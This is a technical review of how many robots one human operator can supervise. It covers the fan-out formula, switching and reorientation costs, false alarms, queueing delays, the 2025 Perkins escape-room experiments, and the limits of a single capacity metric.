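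Using ordinary desktop software mostly involves solving problems and giving commands. Supervising several robots also requires choosing a robot and recovering its context, and Olsen and Wood expected both to take longer as the team grows. A larger team has more robots to check, and the more their situations differ, the more the operator has to relearn at each switch. Olsen and Goodrich point out that people can hold only a few items in short-term memory and keep only a few mental models active at once, so an operator with many robots cannot keep all their situations in mind.

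The time an operator needs to solve problems depends more on the robot, because one that finds its own way around obstacles leaves fewer problems to solve. The time needed to enter a command depends mainly on the interface, and there is no obvious reason for it to grow with the number of robots.

If choosing a robot and recovering context take longer in larger teams, an interaction time measured with two robots will underestimate the time needed with eight. The evidence is mixed. In Olsen and Wood's speed test, interaction effort with bounce robots was lower when fewer robots were active, as they expected. But in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, average interaction time fell slightly as teams grew from two robots to eight. They estimated interaction time from mouse activity, which is a poor measure of time spent thinking.

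### How long switching takes

In laboratory studies, people consistently respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, according to *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010). A warning or time to prepare may reduce these effects. The review also describes a 2006 experiment by Squire and colleagues with a simulated robot game. Switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved, and so did switching between attack and defence.

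In a later experiment, people supervised four or eight robots in a game of capture the flag. They responded faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch to another. The delay from switching was longer when the robots were highly automated, but it did not depend on the number of robots. This is evidence against the idea that switching gets slower as teams grow, though switching between kinds of task is not quite the same as returning to a robot whose situation has changed.

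Designers usually lengthen neglect time by adding automation, but automation can also increase the time an operator needs to catch up with what a robot has been doing. Suppose better software raises neglect time from 60 to 90 seconds. With an interaction time of 15 seconds, the formula predicts an increase from five robots to seven. If the operator also needs an extra 7.5 seconds to catch up, fan-out is 90/22.5 + 1, which is still five.

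Crandall and colleagues estimated switching cost from the robots' performance instead of the operators' responses, measuring the time between the operator's return to a robot and a substantial rise in its performance. Performance can keep falling during that time, so an operator who wants to keep a robot above some minimum has to return before it reaches that minimum. Crandall and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may not always be accurate. One likely problem is that it also includes time spent planning and entering the command. A person who places several waypoints before the robot moves would appear to have a high switching cost even if they understood the situation at once.

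*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) measured how long a single robot stood still before its operator got it moving again. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving two-digit arithmetic problems. They either steered it directly or gave it a series of waypoints. The robot sometimes got stuck. In some sessions, a sound and a flashing icon alerted the operator that it had stopped.

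Without the alarm, people took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot if it had been following waypoints. The alarm removed this difference, so the extra delay probably came from noticing the stop later, though the experiment measured noticing and responding together. A robot that needs less attention lets its operator become absorbed in something else. The average delays were all under three seconds, but there was only one robot, so nobody had to find the right one among several or finish helping another first.

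Operators can also miss information when they switch between robots. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched video from one air and one ground vehicle while a target's icon occasionally changed position on a map. People missed most of these changes when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed, and missed some while switching attention between the vehicles. A person who has missed a change may return to a robot promptly but still give it the wrong instruction.

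In *Impact of Interruptions* (2023), people supervising several robots performed about as well with interruptions as without them, while the number of robots had a large effect on performance. But people reported a higher workload when they were interrupted, especially by something outside the main task. They may have made up for the switching by working harder, which they might not be able to sustain for a whole shift.

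### Adding a switching cost to the formula

Whetten and colleagues credit Goodrich and colleagues with extending the fan-out model to include switching costs. The simplest way to do this is to add the cost to each interaction. If the operator needs 5 seconds to recover the context of a robot and then 15 seconds to help it,

FO = 60/(15 + 5) + 1 = 4

The original timetable had no slack, so even a one-second delay would rule out a fifth robot (60/16 + 1 = 4.75, rounded down to 4). The operator can run four robots if the delay is at most 5 seconds, and three if it is longer than that but no more than 15 seconds.

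Adding the 5 seconds is correct only if the 15 seconds exclude the time needed to recover context. Olsen and Wood's definition includes that time, so the addition would count it twice. But a designer who times someone working with one robot without a break will miss it, because that person never loses track of the robot. Crandall and colleagues had people do arithmetic or steer another robot before returning to the first, so their interaction times should already include much of the switching time.

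### Why reorientation is hard to see in a mouse log

Suppose a log shows a click on robot B at 10 seconds, nothing for the next 6 seconds, and a new waypoint at 16 seconds. During those 6 seconds, the operator may have been working out where B was, planning its route or looking at robot C. Before the click, they may have spent several more seconds checking the team and deciding that B needed help most. The log records only the command clearly, and in Olsen and Wood's experience the command is a minor part of the interaction.

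The log also doesn't show whether an operator is thinking or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich note that eye trackers can reveal differences in how people look at a screen, but they are hard to use in many of the places where robots are useful.

One way around the problem is to reconstruct what the operator could have seen. In *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli studied pairs of people who searched for victims with 24 simulated robots. The log recorded when someone selected a robot or marked a victim, but not when the victim came into view. So they used ray tracing to calculate the area from which each victim was visible, then checked when a robot was inside that area with its camera pointing towards the victim.

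This gave both the time from a victim's appearance to the mark and the time from the robot's selection to the mark. If a victim appears at 0 seconds, and the operator selects the robot at 20 seconds and marks the victim at 50, a log of selections would show a 30-second task and leave out the 20 seconds before it. Even the reconstruction does not show whether the operator spent those 20 seconds on another robot or failed to notice the victim.

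### When software chooses the robot

If operators lose time deciding which robot to help, software that decides for them should save some of that time. It could also reduce waiting by choosing a better order. Suppose two robots stop at once, one needing 30 seconds of help and the other 5. If the operator starts with the longer job, the other robot waits 30 seconds. Starting with the shorter job reduces the wait to 5 seconds.

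*Task switching and single vs multiple alarms* describes two experiments. The first compared showing alarms for all the faulty robots at once, showing them one at a time in order of arrival, and showing no alarms. The second used faults of varying difficulty and included a condition that put the shortest job first. In both experiments, people whose attention was directed to a particular robot did worse than predicted.

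The suggested explanation is that switching is harder when someone else chooses the next robot. Lewis, Chien and colleagues' *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* considers another possible cause in a further analysis, the distance between successive robots. An operator who chooses freely can move to a nearby robot, in surroundings they have just been looking at.

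In Crandall and Cummings's maze task, each interaction took 1.6 seconds longer when software selected the robot. They measured this increase but inferred its cause, because they did not separately time how long people took to recover context. The loss of choice in the alarm experiments is also an inference, drawn from performance that fell short of a prediction.

Gao and colleagues tested whether people stay with one robot for too long. One version of the software suggested moving on after 30 seconds, and another automatically switched to a different robot 5 seconds after that point. Twenty-four pairs tried both versions and a third without guidance. The number of victims found did not differ significantly among the three versions. Forced switches may have interrupted some useful work and ended some hopeless searches, with little effect overall.

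### Attention lost to false alarms

Operators also spend time on robots that do not need help. The extended neglect-tolerance model counts this time as false-alarm demand and adds it to the attention that robots require.

Suppose the operator spends 5 seconds of each 75-second cycle checking a robot that turns out to be fine. The robot keeps working during the check, so its cycle stays at 75 seconds, but it now takes up 20 seconds of the operator's time instead of 15. One person can then serve 75/20, or 3.75, such robots, which in practice means three.

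*Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Acosta Calderon, Mohan and colleagues, 2010) tested the model with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots. Operators used both remote control and partial autonomy in two tasks of different difficulty. The measured robot performance and false-alarm demand largely agreed with the predictions. The harder task increased false-alarm demand and reduced performance. The researchers describe these relationships as proportional, but two levels of difficulty can only show their direction. Agreement on these two measures does not show that the model predicts how many robots a person can run.

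An alarm system can shorten the time a robot waits unnoticed but still take up the operator's attention. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which frequent false alarms made people less willing to act on an alert. When the system often missed real problems, people watched the automated task more closely and did worse at their other work. One analysis of many studies found that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. Goodrich and colleagues found that an alarm helped people notice a stopped robot, but they caution that false alarms can greatly reduce the value of such warnings.

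### How irregular timing creates waits

Robots may have to wait even if switching takes no time and the operator notices every problem at once. In the five-robot timetable, each robot needs attention exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, several robots sometimes need attention at the same time, and at other times none do. The operator's idle time in quiet periods doesn't shorten the waits in busy ones.

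A standard queueing model shows how large the effect can be. One operator serves a fixed number of robots in the order they need attention. Neglect times still average 60 seconds and interaction times 15 seconds, but both now follow exponential distributions, so many are short and a few are very long.

With N robots, the probability that k of them need the operator is proportional to

N!/(N − k)! × (IT/NT)^k

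For three robots, the values for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.094, which add up to 2.219. The operator is therefore free 1/2.219, or 45 per cent, of the time and busy the other 55 per cent. At 15 seconds per interaction, the operator completes one every 27.3 seconds on average, so each robot gets a turn about every 82 seconds. The robot spends 75 of those seconds working on its own or interacting with the operator, and the other 7 waiting.

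The table gives the results for other team sizes. Robots at work are those running unattended. The last column gives the result of Cummings and Mitchell's formula using each team's average wait.

| Robots | Average wait | Operator busy | Robots at work | NT/(IT + WT) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 s | 38% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7 s | 55% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 s | 69% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 19 s | 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
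| 6 | 27 s | 88% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 49 s | 97% | 3.9 | 1.9 |

With five robots, the regular timetable keeps four at work. Random timing with the same average times reduces this to 3.2, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the mission. Exponential times vary quite a lot, so robots would wait less in a task with steadier times.

### A prediction that depends on the team measured

The wait-time formula is meant to predict how many robots an operator can run, but the waits it uses depend on the size of the team. The operator, robots and task are the same in every row of the table, yet the predicted fan-out in the last column is 4.3 when waits are measured with two robots and 1.9 when they are measured with eight.

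Neglect time is fixed here, so it does not offset the longer waits as it did in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment.

Waits depend on team size, so the formula's prediction is consistent only when it equals the team size that produced the waits. With the waits for three robots, the formula gives 3.7, and with the waits for four, it gives 3.2. The prediction and the team size match at about 3.5, so a designer who rounds down would choose three robots. Finding this match requires measuring waits at several team sizes or predicting them with a queueing model.

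Performance can improve beyond even the formula's consistent answer. Going from three robots to four raises the average number at work from 2.2 to 2.8. The formula misses this gain because it counts time spent in queues twice.

### Levelling off and decline

In the queueing model, each extra robot adds some output, but less than the one before. The third adds 0.66 of a working robot and the eighth adds 0.13. The average number of working robots can never exceed four, because an operator who is always busy sends one off every 15 seconds and each works for 60 seconds. Output levels off rather than falling, because a surplus robot at worst waits in the queue.

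If switching adds a fixed 5 seconds to each 15-second interaction, the ceiling drops from four working robots to three, but output still rises towards it as the team grows.

Output can fall if switching gets slower in larger teams. Suppose each robot after the first adds 2 seconds to every interaction, because the operator has more to check and remember. The average number of robots at work then rises to 2.4 with five robots and falls to 2.1 with eight. Olsen and Wood expected switching to slow in this way, but the capture-the-flag experiment found no difference in switching costs between four robots and eight.

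A neglected robot may also be lost or damaged, or fly into danger, as some aircraft did in the simulated strike missions. Better autonomy can make waits less harmful. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, eleven people directed three robots that chased three opponents, while a game of Tetris interrupted the operators at random. Some robots had to be steered, while others wandered without instructions, followed any opponent they met and freed themselves when stuck. The more autonomous robots kept in contact with opponents more often.

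Poor decisions about how many robots to use are another possible cause. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, examined the records of sixteen people who did the maze task with two to eight robots. They point out that people with eight robots could have left two unused and scored about as well as with six. Three people left some unused, but most did not.

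People with eight robots often sent in more robots than could collect anything and ordered them out too late. People with two robots also ordered out more empty-handed robots than people with four or six did, but they usually had time to correct the mistake.

Crandall and colleagues counted the losses and the commands directly. People would plausibly have scored better by using fewer robots, but this is an inference, because nobody told a group with eight robots to use only six. However, a later attempt to correct people's choices by having software select the robots did not improve their scores.

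An overloaded operator has less time for each robot and may also get less from each interaction. Goodrich and colleagues report that, with robots that needed frequent directions, extra time spent on a robot improved its performance more when the workload was low.

It is less certain why performance fell in the search-and-rescue experiments when the number of robots rose from eight to twelve. Wang and colleagues identified steering as the bottleneck, but their comparison cannot separate the time operators spent recovering context from the time robots spent waiting, and either could have contributed to the fall. Separating them would require a record of when each robot needed help, when the operator noticed, and when the operator understood the problem well enough to act.

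## The 2025 experiments on robot ability and operator expectations

In 2025, Perkins and colleagues published a model of fan-out that includes the operator's expectation of how long a robot will work without help. An operator whose expectation is wrong may return long before the robot needs help or long after it has stopped. Michael Goodrich, one of the four researchers, had helped define neglect time two decades earlier.

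Dale Perkins tested the model in three experiments for a doctorate at the University of West Florida. Perkins and colleagues presented the first at ICRA, a robotics conference, in May 2025. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) reported the second at the RO-MAN conference in August. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), added a third on commands to groups of robots. In all three, the model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than older models did.

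### Two times in place of neglect time

A neglect time of 30 seconds, measured in real use, could mean that the robot can't manage any longer or that its operator came back early. The new model replaces neglect time with two quantities:

- how long the robot can in fact operate without help
- how long the operator estimates that it can

The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, an upper limit that an operator would reach only under ideal conditions. Actual fan-out also depends on the operator's estimate of that ability, and it falls further below the potential as the gap between estimate and ability grows.

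This may explain why Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured without an operator were too long to fit their equation. Those times reflected the robot's ability, so they could predict only potential fan-out.

The dissertation describes the human quantity more broadly, as a measure of the operator's attentional strategy, which can differ from their estimate of how long a robot can run unattended. Someone with only two robots may check one every 20 seconds because there is nothing else to do, even though they know it can run for a minute. This micromanagement would show up in their behaviour but not in their estimate. A designer who wants to use the model needs to know whether to measure the strategy or the estimate.

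### An early return and a late one

The following simplified example illustrates the definitions by putting the two times into the original formula, NT/IT + 1, rather than into Perkins and colleagues' own equation.

Suppose an operator has five robots. Each can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, so the potential fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or five. A robot counts as active while it is running or receiving attention.

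One operator expects a robot to last only 30 seconds, so after instructing the first robot, the operator has time to instruct two others before returning to it. Those three robots take up all of the operator's time, and the other two never get an instruction. Actual fan-out is therefore 30/15 + 1, or three.

Another operator expects a robot to last 105 seconds. It stops after 60 and waits for the other 45. A full cycle takes 105 + 15 = 120 seconds, and the robot is active for 75 of them. With five robots, the average number active is 5 × 75/120, or 3.1.

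| Expected time | Robots active | NT/IT + 1, with the robot's ability as NT | NT/IT + 1, with the time until the operator returns as NT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 s | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 105 s | 3.1 | 5 | 8 |

The original formula's errors depend on what the researcher records as neglect time. If the researcher records the robot's ability, the predicted fan-out is too high for both of the operators who misjudge that ability. If the researcher records the time until the operator returns, the prediction is right for the operator who returns early and far too high for the one who returns late.

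The effect of returning late depends on the number of robots. With five robots, the late operator is idle for more than a third of the time. With eight, the same operator would always be busy. On average, five robots (8 × 75/120) would be active, which equals the potential fan-out, and three would be waiting. Adding robots compensates less well for returning early, because each unnecessary interaction uses time that another robot needed.

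The example also shows why a better robot may not help. If new software doubles the robots' ability to 120 seconds, potential fan-out rises from five to nine, but an operator who still comes back after 30 seconds can still run only three. This agrees with one of Perkins's main findings, that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robot's ability, not on autonomy alone.

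Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) objected in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the existing fan-out metric assumed ideal conditions and ignored false alarms, which bring the operator to a robot that could have carried on alone. They redefined fan-out to account for this wasted attention. The 2025 model also covers operators who return too late.

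### The first experiment

The team needed a task that could record the robot's ability, the operator's estimate and the outcome separately. Perkins and colleagues listed 17 earlier studies that used simulations of people working with several robots or software agents. They judged that five had tried to control and measure how long an agent worked independently. Only one had tried to isolate the time a person spent on each agent, and it did not measure how many agents a person could run. To be included in this last count, a simulation had to capture time spent watching an agent as well as time spent giving commands. This excluded Crandall and Cummings's maze task, which they had used to estimate interaction times from mouse activity.

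They therefore built two versions of an escape-room game, and the first experiment probably used the simpler one. The player directs a team of identical robots to pick up keys, each marked with a colour and a letter, and carry them to locks on a flat map. Opening a lock can reveal more keys. A player who works with only one robot can't finish within the time limit.

The robots have very little intelligence. They travel in a straight line to wherever the player sends them, meet no obstacles, and load or unload a key when told to, so a robot's ability is easy to calculate from its speed and the distance it travels. For example, a robot that covers 10 units a second travels alone for 30 seconds to reach a lock 300 units away. The researchers can lengthen or shorten this time by changing the speed.

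While giving instructions, the player estimates how long the robot will work without help. The player then returns to an overall view of the map, which shows a countdown timer for each robot and movements projected from the player's estimates, but not the robots' actual positions.

The software counts the active robots every second, and that count is the measured fan-out.

In the first experiment, both older models overestimated fan-out, as Perkins and colleagues had predicted, and the new model was more accurate. Perkins and colleagues describe the older models as the two most commonly used and say that such models rely on neglect time, so the two were probably NT/IT + 1 and Cummings and Mitchell's version with wait time. If so, the wait-time formula overestimated fan-out here after underestimating it in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment.

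The abstract gives the direction of the errors but not their size. The size matters because the definition of NT/IT + 1 alone can make it exceed the number of active robots by up to one, even if the operator judges everything perfectly. An overestimate of three or four robots would need another explanation, such as the one the new model offers.

The simplicity of the robots also limits what the experiment can show about expectations. The robots travelled straight at constant speed, so a player who misjudged a trip had misjudged a distance or a speed. The first game hardly tested the judgement needed with real robots, whose operators also have to guess whether a robot will get stuck and may trust it too much or too little.

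### Uncertainty in the second experiment

The second experiment used a new task that made the robots harder to predict. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* lists three sources of difficulty: the environment, the robots' behaviour and the interaction between robots and people. The team probably used the second escape room, whose features match these three sources.

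The map has walls, closed doors and traffic that the player does not control. Labels show the letter of the key inside each outer room but not its colour, so several robots may have to search different rooms for the right one.

Each robot plans its own path, using a map of the walls and a view of two squares in every direction. If something blocks the way, the robot looks for another route. Sometimes the only route is blocked, and the player has to cancel the robot's tasks and clear the jam.

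Players can give a robot a queue of tasks, such as going to a room, searching for a yellow key, picking it up and taking it to a door. In some trials, robots also send visual and audible messages to report that they have no task, are changing route, can't find a path or have a problem with a key.

A queue lets a robot work much longer after a single interaction, but it gives the player more steps to misjudge. If the player underestimates each of four steps by 5 seconds, the estimate for the whole queue is 20 seconds too short.

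Robots that change route also make ability harder to measure. When a player interrupts a working robot, nobody can observe how much longer it would have kept working. The software therefore adds the time the robot had already worked to the time left on its planned path, assuming no further changes of route. A robot interrupted after 20 seconds with 25 seconds of its path left gets a recorded ability of 45 seconds.

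This measure can be too low or too high. If traffic would have forced a detour of 15 seconds, the robot could have run for 60 seconds. If another robot would have blocked its only path 5 seconds later, it could have run for only 25 seconds. Perkins and colleagues warned that the measure might need calibration where heavy traffic often causes rerouting.

### Why the new model has a ceiling

After correcting for measurement error, the researchers found that the new model was bounded, unlike the older ones. The worked example suggests why. The robots stop after 60 seconds, but NT/IT + 1 predicts eight robots if the operator waits 105 seconds before returning and twelve if the operator waits 165. The new model predicts no more than five, however long the operator stays away, because the robot's ability limits the prediction.

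The correction matters because an error in measuring ability can make potential fan-out, the upper limit, too high or too low. With an interaction time of 15 seconds, a recorded ability of 45 seconds gives a potential fan-out of four. If the robots can in fact run for 60 seconds, a good operator might keep an average of 4.5 active and appear to exceed the limit. Correcting the ability to 60 seconds raises the limit to five.

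This finding is stronger if the correction was based on how often traffic delayed the robots, because the measured fan-out is then an independent check. If the correction was chosen to bring the predictions closer to the measured fan-out, the limit might hold only because of that choice, so the correction would need testing on new sessions.

A ceiling also does not protect against errors in interaction time. If the software recorded only 7.5 seconds of each 15-second interaction, the potential fan-out in the example would be nine instead of five. The escape rooms reduce this risk by giving each robot its own view, so the software can record the time an operator spends looking at a robot as well as the time spent giving it commands.

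The second study also identified changes that could make all the models more accurate, including the older ones. Some of the error in the older models may therefore come from how researchers measure the input times. The dissertation argues that calibration helps the bounded model in cases where the unbounded models still fail.

### Commands to groups of robots

The older formulas assume the operator deals with one robot at a time. In the third experiment, Perkins extended the new model to cases where one command directs a group of robots.

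Suppose one 15-second command sends four of the same invented robots off for 60 seconds. The operator can keep five such groups going, or 20 robots. Dividing the 15 seconds among the four robots gives 3.75 seconds each, so NT/IT + 1 becomes 60/3.75 + 1, or 17 robots. The result is three short because the formula adds only one robot for those receiving attention, when the operator is attending to four.

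According to Perkins, operators needed group commands to run large teams, but these commands made it harder to observe and direct individual robots. For example, an operator who tells four robots to search a corridor may not notice that one has stopped at a doorway. Even after noticing, the operator may have no way to help that robot without interrupting the other three.

An operator can recover some of this control by spending more time on each group. If checking individual robots adds 10 seconds per cycle while the group keeps working, each group takes 25 seconds of a 75-second cycle. The operator can then run three groups, or 12 robots instead of 20.

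The dissertation describes the trade-off as quantifiable and reports that the extended model predicted performance accurately for both group and individual commands. It also concludes that group commands make the older models obsolete. That conclusion is fair for systems that rely on group commands. But the older models were meant for robots that each need separate attention, so outperforming them with group commands is a weak test of the extended model.

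*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* examines cases in which it is better to leave a robot swarm alone for a while before giving it a new goal, because an immediate command can make the swarm take longer to reach that goal. The best time for the operator to return then depends on what the whole group is doing, as well as on how long each robot can run.

### Expectations recorded during the same runs

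In the first escape room, players gave their estimates during the same sessions that produced the measured fan-out. They made each estimate before they could know how long that robot would last, so they were not simply reporting what they had seen. But a designer would not have these estimates before running any sessions. The comparison shows that ability and expectation together account for fan-out better than neglect time does, but not that anyone could have forecast the result for a new operator.

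The new model also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a measurement of the operator's judgement that the older models lack. A harder test would be to take estimates from one group of people with a few robots and use them to predict how many robots a different group could run. Crandall and colleagues used separate groups in this way in their three-robot maze study.

The countdown timers spared players from having to remember every estimate, but they may also have strengthened the link between estimates and behaviour. A player who had guessed 30 seconds saw a timer run out after 30 seconds and had a clear reason to return to the robot. On an ordinary control screen, the operator might see that the robot was still moving and leave it alone, whatever they had first expected. It is therefore uncertain whether estimates would predict behaviour as well without the timers.

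Even a player with an accurate estimate may return late. Suppose a robot can run for 60 seconds and the player expects this, but two other robots stop at the same moment and the player reaches this one after 90 seconds. A model based only on the robot's ability and the player's estimate would predict no lost time, because it leaves out the queue. Measuring attentional strategy from behaviour would capture the delay but would not separate queueing from misjudgement, much as neglect time does not separate the effects of the robot and the operator.

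### Active robots and the size of the team

In both escape rooms, a robot counts as active if it is doing anything, so one carrying the wrong key to the wrong door counts as much as one about to open the last lock. Perkins and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to tell how many agents are working effectively towards the goal. An operator who keeps six robots moving aimlessly would therefore have a higher measured fan-out than one who escapes using four.

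The choice of measure also affects whether a formula's prediction looks too high or too low, as it did in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment. The 2025 experiments found that the older models overestimate the number of active robots, but the models might not overestimate the number at which performance plateaus.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a seemingly opposite result. In its mathematical analysis and simulations, the largest team a person could manage was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. Variation in interaction and neglect times and the order in which the operator served the robots both affected this maximum.

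These findings can both be true because a team includes robots that are waiting. For example, the late operator with eight robots has five active on average and three waiting, so a formula that predicts six would overestimate the number of active robots and underestimate the team size.

### Support from other researchers

All three experiments come from the same small group, and no other team appears to have repeated them. The source code for both escape rooms is public, so others could run the same tasks with new participants or change how the robots behave. Perkins and colleagues designed the software to record the inputs for several popular models as well as their own, so another team could compare them on the same sessions.

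Other researchers still estimate operator load without a separate term for the operator's judgement. *Reverse to Advance* estimates that ten robots would take as much as 30.8 per cent of the operator's time on one of its four tasks, but it makes no allowance for an operator who steps in too early or too late.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that operators differ in when they return to a robot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared people at three levels of expertise in four scenarios. Expertise significantly affected when people intervened (p = 0.006, effect size 0.10), as did the scenario, which had a larger effect (0.31). The effect of expertise did not differ significantly between scenarios. A designer who measured intervention times only with experts could therefore get the wrong times for novices, even with identical robots.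 The study supports the model's premise that the operator matters, but it does not test the model's predictions because it did not measure fan-out.

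## Whether one capacity number is a sound design metric

Designers usually need fan-out to choose an interface, hire operators or decide how many robots to buy. A number that is good enough for one of these decisions may be useless for another.

### What the number is good for

Olsen and Wood describe fan-out as a measure of how much robots leverage the user's attention. Olsen and Goodrich pair it with free time, the share of the operator's time that one robot leaves free. A robot that takes up 20 per cent of the operator's time has a fan-out of five and leaves 80 per cent free. Fan-out is suitable when operators will spend the remaining time on more robots, and free time when they have other work to do.

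Another argument is that prediction reduces the amount of testing needed. Crandall and Cummings (2007) point out that without measures that predict performance in untested conditions, developers would need an impossible number of user studies. A developer comparing three interfaces in four environments with five team sizes would have 60 conditions to test. If twelve people each did an eight-minute session in every condition, the missions would take 96 hours. Measuring neglect and interaction times with one team size would take about 19 hours.

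Fan-out can also rank competing interfaces, which is what Olsen and Wood wanted interaction effort for. Ranking needs less accuracy than prediction, because a formula that overestimates fan-out by 30 per cent for both interfaces still ranks them correctly. The order can be wrong if the errors differ. For example, NT/IT + 1 omits waiting time, so it would rank an interface higher for saving two seconds per command even if that interface hid the warning that a robot had stopped.

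Cummings and Mitchell use the formula as an upper limit, which suggests that it could also rule out impossible staffing plans. If each robot needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75, twelve robots need 180 seconds in the same period, which no operator can supply. But this holds only if the robots need all of that attention. In Crandall and Cummings's maze task, people did best with four to six robots, but times measured with two robots gave a limit of 2.2 because much of the attention people gave to two robots was optional.

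### How the best team size depends on the cost of losses

Larger teams in the maze task collected more objects but also lost more robots, and the score subtracted one object for each robot lost. The invented figures below show how changing that penalty affects the score.

| Robots | Objects collected | Robots lost | Score if losses are free | Score if a robot costs 1 object | Score if a robot costs 3 | Score if a robot costs 6 |
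|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 3.8 | −4.0 |

The best team size is eight robots if losses carry no penalty. It falls to six, four and then two as the penalty rises, even though the operator and the robots stay the same.

Someone has to decide how many objects a lost robot is worth, and that value determines a single best team size. Reporting the values at which the best size changes makes the result more useful. Going from four robots to six gains 1.2 objects and loses another 0.8 of a robot, so it is worthwhile if a lost robot is worth less than 1.5 objects. Going from six to eight is worthwhile only if a lost robot is worth less than a third of an object. A designer who can't decide whether a robot is worth half an object or a whole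 one can therefore still choose six.

The exact peak also matters little where the curve is flat. If each lost robot subtracts one object from the score, teams of four and six score 9.4 and 9.8, a difference that only a large experiment could detect. An estimate that is off by two robots would do little harm there, which is a good defence of a rough formula. However, the curve may be steeper on one side than the other. If each lost robot subtracts three objects, a team of four scores best, while a team of two scores 0.8 points lower, a team of six 1.2 lower, and a team of eight 4.4 lower. Designers who are unsure of the number should usually choose the smaller team, which is also cheaper.

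### Differences between operators and between tasks

Suppose ten operators can run at most 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 robots. The average is 5.5, but a team of five robots would overload three of the operators, while a team of four would overload only one.

Some of these differences may have little to do with robots. In the maze experiment, the average time a person took to find a city on a map of the United States correlated at about −0.72 with their score, so capacity in that task depended partly on how quickly people could search the map.

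Averages also hide rare delays. If 99 waits last 5 seconds and one lasts 7 minutes, the average is only about 9 seconds. For an aircraft circling near air defences, the long wait could determine whether the mission succeeds. One remedy is to define capacity by a standard, such as the largest team that 90 per cent of operators can run without leaving any vehicle waiting for more than a minute. This is still a single number, but estimating it takes far more data because long waits are rare.

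The number also applies only to a particular task and interface. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies so much with the task, the control method and the robots' behaviour that defining a universal swarm size is impractical. This is a good reason to quote the number with its conditions, but designers can still use it to compare two interfaces on the same task. The number depends on training too. Whetten and colleagues' participants trained for 20 to 30 minutes, and a designer would need separate figures for novices and experienced operators.

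### Robots that work in groups

Group commands are a more serious problem for a single capacity number, because the operator no longer deals with each robot separately. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, describes studies in which people controlled the swarm as a whole, and neither workload nor the number of instructions changed significantly with the size of the swarm.

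An operator who directs five groups of ten robots has a fan-out of 50. If each group grows to twenty, fan-out doubles to 100 with no extra work for the operator. Counting groups instead of robots gives a more meaningful limit, and the 2025 model of fan-out can account for group commands. But this limit applies only while the groups work as intended. If three robots from different groups get stuck, the operator may have to deal with them one at a time.

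The assumption of independence also fails when robots share work, because one robot's neglect time is then a weaker predictor of what the team can do.

### Performance curves and separate measures

A full curve of performance against team size avoids many of these problems. If robots become cheaper, a designer with separate curves for objects and losses can choose a new team size without repeating the experiment.

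Such curves do not take very long to measure in a short simulated task. Crandall and Cummings planned 72 eight-minute sessions to cover four team sizes, which is less than ten hours of missions, plus training. With three-hour missions, the same plan would take 216 hours.

A curve still doesn't explain why performance levels off. For that purpose, Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, propose three classes of measures:

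- Interaction efficiency covers how long an interaction takes and how much it improves the robot's performance.
- Neglect efficiency covers how long and how well a robot works while the operator is busy elsewhere.
- Attention allocation efficiency covers how quickly and how well the operator chooses which robot to help next.

The first two classes include the times in NT/IT + 1 but add performance. Suppose two types of robot can both run for 60 seconds before their performance falls below the minimum. One works at 90 per cent of its capacity during that time and the other at 50 per cent. They have the same neglect time, but the first gets nearly twice as much done.

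Neglect time and interaction time are also more informative when reported separately. A design with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds has a fan-out of five, as does one with times of 20 and 5 seconds, but the second design makes the operator switch three times as often. If each switch takes another 3 seconds, fan-out falls to 4.3 for the first design and 3.5 for the second.

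Attention allocation is the hardest to measure, because judging an operator's choice requires knowing the best one. Crandall and Cummings suggest instead measuring how long robots wait unnoticed. Researchers would have to separate that waiting time from time spent in queues, which depends on all three aspects of the team.

In the maze task, designers could also use separate measures to see what to improve. With eight robots, neglect time was mostly the time a robot took to reach its goal, so Crandall and Cummings suggested letting robots choose their own goals. The correlation between map searches and scores was a reason to help operators with identification. Crandall and Cummings tested both ideas in a later experiment with 64 people. Designers would not have identified either change from the fan-out estimates of two to four robots.

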